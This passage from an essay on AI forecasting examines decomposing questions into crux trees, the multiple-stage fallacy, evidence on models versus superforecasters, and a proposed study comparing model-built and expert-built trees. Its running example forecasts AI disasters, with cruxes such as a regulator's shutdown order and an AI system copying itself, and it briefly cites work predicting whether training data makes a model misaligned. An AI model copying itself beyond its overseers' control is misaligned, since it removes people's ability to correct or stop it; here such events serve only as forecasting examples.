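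Simple methods used to be hard to beat. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot from Metaculus came second out of 96 by doing one news search, running a short prompt five times on OpenAI's o3 and combining the answers. The winner wrote separate research reports on historical rates and on the details of the case, but its lead was within the margin of error. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by fall 2025, the top five elaborate bots beat their simple baselines by 5 to 11 points per question, on a score that compares each bot's accuracy with its rivals'. Something in the elaborate bots now seems to help, but the scores don't show whether subquestions are responsible.

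Keeping a list of open questions is a milder form of the same idea. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) had models update notes after every search. The notes contained a probability, a confidence level, evidence for and against, and questions still to answer. Murphy measured accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. On 400 test cases, the notes raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it by 0.4 for GPT-5.4, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment added all the notes at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the open questions.

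### Learning which factors to look at

A model may also choose poor subquestions. For example, to forecast whether an app will top a download chart, it might look into the app's overall popularity even though recent changes in rank are more informative. *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a memory of past cases.

The forecaster lists up to five factors, uses them to plan its searches and then makes an overall judgment, so the factors serve as research prompts. The memory groups questions by type, such as sports matches or commodity prices, and lists useful factors, evidence to check, common mistakes and calibration advice for each type. After a batch of questions resolves, the model analyzes each one again with the later evidence, compares this analysis with its original reasoning and revises the memory. The memory is supposed to keep only general lessons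 and leave out the answers.

The table gives average Brier scores over four weeks. These scores add up the errors for every possible answer, so they aren't comparable with those from the other studies.

| Model and question set | No memory | Initial memory only | Memory updated weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
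| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.243 | 0.216 |

Both parts of the memory contributed. For GPT-5-mini on FutureX, removing the lessons about factors worsened the score from 0.187 to 0.207, and removing the calibration advice worsened it to 0.205. The researchers had used the first of the four weeks to choose a setting, which could have made the results look too good. But on six later weeks of FutureX, the memory still improved the score from 0.227 to 0.196.

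The ablations show that a model chooses or uses factors better when it has lessons from similar questions. They don't show that decomposition helps, because the version without memory also began by listing factors. In a tree about AI disasters, those lessons could help with near-term cruxes such as regulators' orders, since many similar questions have already resolved, but they can't help with the link between an order and a disaster.

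### Subquestions as factors

The case for calculating the forecast from a model's other answers, instead of asking for it directly, is weaker. For every model in Potash's coherence tests, the P(U) implied by its other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer less than half the time.

Murphy also tried replacing the model's overall judgment with Bayes' rule. After each search, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, and how typical if it were no. The program added 0.5 to each rating and divided the yes rating by the no rating to get a likelihood ratio. It then multiplied the odds of a yes by each ratio.

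Suppose three searches in the running example each get ratings of 8 for a disaster and 4 for no disaster. Each ratio is 8.5 / 4.5, or 1.89, and multiplying them together raises a P(U) of 12% to 48%. But if all three searches returned reports of the same accident, the calculation counts one piece of evidence three times. Murphy therefore weakened every ratio by raising it to a power. The best version used a power of 0.35, which would raise P(U) to only 21%.

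Even so, the calculation did worse than the model's judgment. On 80 questions, the best version had a Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the overall judgment from the same searches. The starting probabilities alone scored 0.136. Murphy chose the power that worked best on these same questions, so the comparison favored the calculation. In the versions that ignored earlier searches, the best power was 0.05 at most, so the program did best when it gave the evidence almost no weight. However, typicality ratings are a crude substitute for likelihoods, and the test had no subquestions or trees.

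Telling a model in its prompt to reason this way doesn't seem to help either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that most prompts made a negligible difference. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning reduced accuracy, and so did a superforecaster's prompt that used conditional odds ratios.

Combining signals with a formula can work well when there are data to fit the formula to. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested predictions of whether training data would make a model misaligned, scoring them by AUROC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen yes case above a randomly chosen no case (0.5 for guessing). Seventeen leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 unaided. A system that broke the problem into four signals and combined them with a trained formula scored 0.801. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.785 when given the same four signals, but its probabilities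 were much less well calibrated than the formula's.

In that test, most of the improvement in ranking came from the signals, and the calibration came from the formula. But the formula's weights were learned from cases with known outcomes, and nobody has a similar set of resolved AI disasters for estimating how much weight to give a shutdown order.

### When decomposition helps people

Researchers tested whether people answer questions better in parts long before language models existed. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 people into a group that answered questions directly and a group that answered them in parts. The second group gave better answers, especially on subjects that people knew little about.

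In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that this advantage had limits. They reanalyzed two earlier studies in which people estimated a quantity by multiplying estimates of its parts. This decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. In new experiments with 280 people and ten problems, decomposition again helped with extreme, uncertain quantities but often made other estimates worse.

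A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an estimate has four factors, each typically too high or too low by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 4. That is better than a direct guess that would be wrong by a factor of 10, but worse than one that would be wrong by a factor of 2.

By this reasoning, decomposition is most promising for questions like the risk of human extinction from AI, where informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 50 or more. It should help less on a question where most people already say 40% to 60%. However, the studies used quantities with known values, so the pattern may not hold for the probability of something that has never happened.

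A tree also averages its branches, which reduces some errors. If the 25% and the 8% in the running example are each typically wrong by 4 points, P(U) will typically be wrong by about 3 points if the errors are independent. If one mistaken assumption makes both 4 points too high, P(U) will also be 4 points too high.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking an event into a chain of necessary stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. In one of his examples, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won. A single result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages is much stronger than he looked at the start, so 50% was probably too low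 for the last stage.

Suppose an AI disaster requires six stages, and each has an 80% chance when considered separately. Multiplying those chances gives 0.8⁶, or 26%. But if each later stage has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the correct probability is 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or 62%.

When all the stages depend on the same thing, later stages become more likely once earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI systems are hard to control, and each stage has a 98% chance of happening if they are and a 38% chance if they aren't. Each stage then has an 80% chance by itself, but the chance of all six is again 62%, nearly all of it from cases where the systems are hard to control.

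A model's reluctance to give probabilities near 100% makes the problem worse. If it moves the correct 80% and 95% a tenth of the way toward 50%, they become 77% and 90.5%, and the chain gives 47% instead of 62%. The same bias would lower a direct answer of 62% only to 61%.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same event, such as the running example's disasters without a shutdown order.

This is a good objection to careless chains, but it doesn't apply to every tree. If each probability is conditional on all the earlier answers and the tree includes every branch, the calculation follows the law of total probability and has no built-in bias toward low answers. The result can still be wrong if the probabilities are wrong, and a model may give an unconditional probability where the tree needs a conditional one.

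Adding more routes can also make the total probability too high. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) found that people's probabilities for the separate ways an event could happen often add up to more than their probability for the event itself. A model that lists a dozen routes to an event might make the same mistake, or count overlapping routes twice.

### Checking a model's tree for this bias

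A builder can start by asking the model for two probabilities for each later stage, one without conditions and one assuming that all the earlier stages have happened. If both are the same, say 80%, the model should explain why the earlier stages don't change the probability of the later one. In a branching tree, the equivalent warning sign is a crux with the same probability on every branch.

Changing the number of stages is a more revealing test. Suppose a model gives 80% for each of six stages. Asked about them in three pairs, it gives 78% for each pair, conditional on the earlier pairs. Asked about the whole chain at once, it gives 60%. The implied totals are 26%, 47% and 60%, so the answer depends heavily on how finely the builder divided the question. This shows that the 26% is unreliable, though it doesn't prove that 60% is right.

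The builder can also have the model construct a chain of events that leads to no disaster, such as companies detecting the problem and regulators acting. If one chain gives a 26% chance of disaster and the other gives a 30% chance of no disaster, 44% of the probability is missing. Much of it probably belongs to routes that neither chain includes. To find them, the builder can ask the model for the chance of a disaster if a particular stage doesn't happen. Any answer above zero means that the stage isn't necessary for a disaster and the tree needs another branch.

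Passing these checks wouldn't show that a tree gives better forecasts than asking the question directly. Testing that would require comparing three forecasts for each of a set of short-range questions: an average of repeated direct forecasts, an overall judgment after research on subquestions, and a P(U) calculated from a tree. All three would need the same amount of computing and the same cutoff date for research. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

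A test would also need more questions than most studies have used. Judging by how much the results varied in the experiment by Bosse and colleagues, it would need about 1,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.009 in the Brier score. If half of that improvement came from the extra research, detecting the other half would take about 6,000 questions.

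## Comparing trees built by models with trees built by people

If the ultimate question U is about 2040, it will take until then to learn whether a model's tree or an expert's tree gives the better forecast. A fair comparison before then has to use several measures of the trees themselves, because precise questions may still be uninformative about U.

| Quality | Measure | Who or what can judge it |
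|---|---|---|
| Resolvability | Share of nodes that can be settled from the written criteria | Human resolvers who did not write the questions |
| Informativeness | Percent of maximum VOI for the whole set of cruxes | Panels of people with different views of U |
| Coverage | Share of the routes to U on which the tree would give a warning | Experts who built none of the trees |
| Redundancy | Sum of the cruxes' separate scores compared with the score for the set | The same panels |
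| Coherence | Size of the contradictions before any repair | A program |
| Accuracy | Brier scores of the nodes that resolve | Events |
| Cost | Money and hours, including discarded drafts | The builders' records |

Resolvability is hard to judge for distant nodes. One way to test it is to invent several news reports about the event and give them to five people along with the question's resolution criteria. If they disagree about whether the question resolved yes, real resolvers probably will too.

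Coverage can be measured by how often U would happen without any of the tree's warnings. In the running example, 43% of disasters happen without a shutdown order, and 21% happen with neither an order nor an AI system copying itself. This measure should be used alongside VOI, because an event that is almost certain to happen, such as any AI accident making the news, would precede nearly every disaster without being a useful warning.

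Accuracy scores depend on how hard the nodes are to forecast. Even a perfect forecaster would expect a Brier score of 0.25 on events with a 50% chance, but only about 0.02 on events with a 2% chance. Forecasts for a tree of near-certainties would therefore look more accurate than forecasts for a tree of open questions. To prevent this, every builder should forecast the nodes in every tree.

### Whose beliefs define informativeness

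VOI depends on the probabilities used to calculate it, so the same tree can score differently for different forecasters. Suppose one tree contains the two 2070 questions about alignment from the tree study by McCaslin and colleagues, and another contains the study's 2030 questions about AI shutting people out of services and about extinction-level pathogens. The study's worried experts would have chosen one tree and its skeptical superforecasters the other. The table shows the average percent of maximum VOI for each tree's two questions.

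| Tree | Experts | Superforecasters | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, 2070 | 12.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Exclusion and pathogens, 2030 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

The alignment tree clearly wins if the groups' scores are averaged, but only because the experts' percentages are larger. If each group gets one vote, the result is a tie. I see no neutral way to combine the groups, so it's better to report them separately. Readers can then look at the scores from people whose starting views resemble their own.

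The study also can't show whether profession or opinion caused the difference, because every expert who rated the questions was worried and every superforecaster was skeptical. A comparison of trees also needs to include skeptical experts and worried forecasters.

Letting a builder score its own tree is circular. Suppose a model proposes the shutdown-order crux and keeps P(c) at 30% and P(U|not-c) at 8%, but raises P(U|c) from 25% to 40%. If it recalculates P(U) as 17.6%, the crux's score rises from 6.3% of the maximum to 14.7%, even though the question is the same. No coherence check would detect the exaggeration, because the numbers are still coherent.

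CruxBench uses market prices, so the builder does not do the scoring. But few markets on events in 2040 have enough trading to be useful, and prices reflect traders' own opinions. Using proxies for a missing group does not solve the problem either, because the tree study's proxies were bad at predicting what experts would find informative.

### Comparing trees with no nodes in common

Two tree builders may have no questions in common, and may not even think in the same basic concepts, as with Arjun and Bernice in the earlier example. For such cases, *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests having each person forecast on the other's tree, then asking whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much each event matters or how the events are correlated.

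Matching the questions by their wording doesn't work, because cruxes as similar as the two about the Louvre arrests can score very differently. It is safer to use the same U for both trees and measure how much the same judge would learn about U from each one.

For instance, suppose an expert's tree contains only the shutdown order and a model's tree contains only the copying crux. In the earlier ranking, the pair scored 3.3 points less than the sum of their separate scores. The trees therefore share 3.3 points of information, over half of what the order provides, although one question is about governments and the other about software. If the expert's tree contained the safety treaty instead, the two trees would share no information, so the treaty would add something new to the model's tree.

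Combining two trees of four cruxes each would require 511 probabilities from every judge, so a practical version would combine only the best two cruxes from each tree, which requires 31. Each judge should also use the same P(U) for both trees. Otherwise, a tree might score better only because the judge saw it second, after changing her mind about U.

Counting questions by topic is an easier way to check coverage. McCaslin and colleagues sorted their interview questions and the forecasting platforms' questions into four categories. Harm from AI made up 20% of the category labels for the interview questions and 7% for the platform questions, while AI capabilities and investment made up 36% of the labels for the interview questions and 48% for the platform questions. These counts can show that a tree has few questions about a subject, but not that the subject is important.

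### Direct comparisons

No published study seems to have had the same judges evaluate whole trees built by models and by experts for the same ultimate question. CruxBench compares models only with each other. Mixed teams of experts and models also seem to be untested.

The closest thing to a direct test is a small blind tournament at Manifest 2023, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 beat the human participants at writing cruxes. Half of the participants wrote cruxes for a hard question, such as what percentage of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged the cruxes by making forecasts. The writers were conference attendees working in a single session, not experts with a research budget. The scoring formula also rewarded contradictory estimates, so a confusing crux could have scored well. An ordinary version of GPT-3.5 later came last on CruxBench, so it is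 doubtful that the tournament win reflected great skill.

Adler (2025), a professional question writer, reached the opposite conclusion about resolvability in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, which reviewed questions about the war in Ukraine from four leading models of the time. ChatGPT tended to write questions about United Nations action, which Russia can veto. Gemini's questions relied on exact casualty figures being available. Claude wrote a question with a 50% threshold for sanctions but didn't define how to measure it, and Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting ended.

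These faults are real, and a builder can use them as a checklist. But Adler knew which model had written what, gave no scores, and leads the question team at Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work. The models also worked from a single prompt. As described earlier, expert forecasters accepted about three-quarters of one system's questions after automatic checks and heavy filtering.

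Outside forecasting, *IntelliAsk* (2026) compared questions written by human reviewers and three models about 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Annotators read each paper and scored the questions without knowing their source. The study describes models as weak at questions that require critical thinking and knowledge of the field. This is only weak evidence about question trees, because finding a flaw in a paper differs from finding an event that would change a forecast, and all three models are now old.

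### How models compare with superforecasters

The evidence on whether models or people forecast more accurately is much better. ForecastBench uses questions generated from data series, such as economic statistics, and questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led models by 0.017 Brier points and projected that models would catch up in November.

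In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had caught up with superforecasters. Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It generates subquestions as part of its research, but the leaderboard can't show how much they contribute.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the benchmark compares new systems with an old human baseline. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. Meanwhile, Metaculus has run a live contest in which people and bots answer the same questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a negligible margin (p = 0.935), though the four best individual forecasters were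 still human. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

Together, these results show that the best AI systems have reached the level of top human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. Three differences make it unsafe to assume the same for trees:

- **No price to copy.** ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten that price after correction for the number of tests, and neither had the superforecasters' median. A newly written crux has no price.
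- **Conditional questions.** Alexander reports that experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these. They expected a proper benchmark within a few months.
- **Sudden change.** Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may abruptly change course. AI development might well behave like this. People find it hard to predict too: Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year.

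### Models and people as judges

Using models to judge the trees would save money, but researchers have found that model judges can favor longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. A bias toward related models can also be hard to rule out. In CruxBench, a Claude model resolved every crux, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of resolvable cruxes, at 95.2%. That result could reflect bias, or Opus may have written clearer questions. The human check covered only about 20 cruxes per model, too few to detect favoritism of a few percentage points.

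Model judges also seem better at assessing form than originality, though original cruxes are the ones a tree most needs. In *STRIVE* (2025), older models and human experts rated the same educational questions. With the study's improved method, the models' scores exactly matched the experts' on 69–75% of questions for grammar, but only 49–61% for novelty.

Adding more models to the panel may not help much. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so agreement among three models may be little more evidence than one model's forecast.

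Human ratings also have serious problems. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that people's ratings of forecasters' explanations had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts, but 0.62 with a measure of the explanations' length. Raters also agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A composite score based on patterns detected by language models had a higher correlation with accuracy, 0.23. Judges of trees should therefore supply probabilities, from which a program can calculate VOI, instead of rating how good each crux seems.

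### A study that would settle it

The study would begin with a set of ultimate questions on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Half would resolve within two years and half much later. For each question, a model, a group of experts and a mixed team would each build a tree of four cruxes, at least two of which would resolve within a year. All three would have the same cutoff date for research.

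Each tree would have the same budget, say $5,000. That might buy 25 hours of expert time at $200 an hour, including the work of professional question writers. The model's budget would pay for thousands of calls, which could be spread over several models. Peng and colleagues found that a suitably weighted pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single forecaster in 11 of 16 comparisons, so the most expensive model isn't necessarily the best use of the money. A second model tree built for $100 would show whether the extra spending helped.

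Resolvers would test the original wording, because editing it first would hide flaws in the criteria. An editor would then give all the trees the same style and length before the panels saw them, because people might otherwise recognize a model's prose or reward longer questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers a good way to check the blinding. Its reviewers saw 192 research documents, half from AI agents and half from real papers, and said whether each was real, AI-generated or impossible to tell. Because the split was even, nobody could do well by always guessing the same source.

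Four human panels would estimate the probabilities: worried experts, skeptical experts, worried forecasters and skeptical forecasters. None of their members would have built a tree. A panel of models from other companies could also give estimates, which would be scored separately. The builders would forecast every near-term node, including those in their rivals' trees, and human resolvers who didn't know the source would resolve the nodes. The panels would then estimate U again, to show whether their estimates changed as they had predicted.

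The number of ultimate questions matters more than the number of judges. If the gap between model and expert trees typically varied from question to question by twice its average size, the study would need about 34 ultimate questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Twelve would be enough only if the average gap were almost as large as its variation between questions.

Real events would still test only one branch of each crux. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this limit by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Forecasters read a report on a game at turn 60 and predict later turns. Researchers can copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a country's government, and play on from both versions. That measures the effect of causing an event. To find P(U|c), they would instead replay the unchanged game many times and count how often U follows c. This method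 would suit a side experiment in which builders write trees for these games and learn within days how good both branches were. However, the game is much simpler than the world, and in a pilot with ten people, the group's average forecast did little better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

The main study could come out in several ways:

| Result | What it would show |
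|---|---|
| Model trees match expert trees with all four human panels, and their nodes resolve cleanly | Experts' time is better spent judging trees than building them |
| Model trees do well with skeptics but badly with worried panels | Models miss the concerns of one camp, and builders should interview that camp |
| Mixed teams beat both | Experts and models contribute different cruxes |
| Mixed teams only match models | The experts added cost without making the trees better |
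| Only the model panel prefers model trees | Model judges share the builders' assumptions or favor their style |
| Model trees are informative but many nodes fail to resolve | People should check the wording and leave the ideas to models |
| Panels don't move as predicted when nodes resolve | Estimated VOI is a poor guide, whoever built the tree |

If model and expert trees scored about the same, the next step would depend on the margin of error. A 95% interval for the difference in scores that extended one point of maximum VOI either way would justify using whichever tree costs less. If the interval extended ten points either way, the study would need more ultimate questions.
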